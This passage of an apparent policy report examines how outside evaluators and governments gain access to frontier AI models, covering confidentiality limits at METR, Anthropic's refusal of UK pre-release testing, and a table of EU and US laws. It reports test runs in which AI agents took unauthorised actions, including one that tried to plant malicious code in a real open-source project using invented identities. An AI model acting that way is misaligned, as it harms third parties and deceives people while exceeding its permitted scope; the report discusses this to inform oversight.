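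These precautions protect the companies if someone at METR is careless or an attacker gets in, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. The precautions also create some of the problems of compartmentalisation within METR. A colleague who has never seen a model's transcripts cannot notice that the team has misread them. Someone who found a flaw in one company's tests may be unable to warn the team that is about to rely on similar tests at another. Outsiders should not infer anything from METR staff's silence about a rumour, because the policy requires much the same silence whether the rumour is true or false.

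### A model the UK institute did not get

Governments also depend on developers' permission to test models. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model before release, and in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic.

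Anthropic does not appear to have given a reason. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, because its abilities in cybersecurity and biology could be misused. That restriction may be the reason, although the institute still got to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted in the same way after a US government review.

Another possibility involves the institute's own tests. A few weeks earlier it had reported 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. Investigators found no harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic said that failures of security controls and of the model's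 behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations.

The order of events could suggest that Anthropic shut out a tester that had embarrassed it, or equally that it was being cautious about a test set-up from which a model had reached a real target. Outsiders cannot tell which without a stated reason, and the same would apply to any company's future refusal of access.

Whatever its motive, the refusal meant a missed chance to check a reported safety improvement before release, when Anthropic could still have changed the safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of its simulation runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The institute was unusually well placed to check this because it had just seen the older model misbehave. Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version, uses the same underlying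 model but blocks some of the most sensitive work, so testing it later is only a partial substitute.

### What the law requires

A law can give outsiders access that a company cannot withdraw, but many rules on frontier AI require companies to publish information rather than grant access. The table compares three laws with two voluntary commitments.

| Measure | Who must act | Whom they must admit, and to what | From when | Penalty |
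|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The European Commission or experts it appoints, with access to the model and, if requested, its source code | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed its safety chapter, for their most capable models | Qualified independent evaluators, with "appropriate" access and some exceptions | Published July 2025 | None of its own, but signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the Act |
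| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No one; they must disclose how they use outside assessors | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No one; they must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Independent outside auditors; access unspecified | Signed September 2026 | None in law |

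The EU's power is the strongest of these. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access for an evaluation. A company with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million, roughly 300 times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York. But the power matters only if the Commission uses it. The Commission may test a model to investigate systemic risks, but it may test for compliance only when documents have not provided enough information. It also does not have to publish its findings in the detail an academic would want.

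The power is clearest for models on the European market. It is less certain how far it extends to the models outsiders know least about, which are those a company uses only internally and those, such as Mythos 5.1, that only American organisations can use.

The Code of Practice comes closer to requiring the kind of independent testing METR does. A signatory must use outside evaluators for its most capable models unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter if evaluators remain as scarce as METR's hiring trouble suggests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

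The White House accord covers Meta but is less demanding. It lists independent evaluation among four safety measures on a single page and does not specify how to carry it out. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". OpenAI's November agreements show that it can have some influence, but also that a company can cite it to support almost any arrangement with an outsider.

Two California bills from 2025 address different parts of the problem. SB 813, as introduced, would let private bodies approved by the state certify developers that volunteer, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to admit assessors, but the certifiers might compete for business by being lenient. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, which would help the public judge auditors but would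 not give them access to laboratories.

Laws must also address the risk of giving outsiders access to secrets. MINT Research describes an argument Carly Tryens made on AVERI's site that audit rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. Tryens favours secure enclaves, where auditors could work with sensitive material under technical controls on what they see and take away. If enclaves worked well, a company could no longer refuse access merely by citing the risk of a leak. Someone independent would still have to confirm that the company had put the right records in the enclave.

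Outsiders can also gain access through the courts. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the number depends on what the state counts as an incident. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and OpenAI will not be able to restrict the questioning to staff it has approved. The public may see much less than the state, because companies can ask a judge to seal trade secrets and many lawsuits settle before trial.
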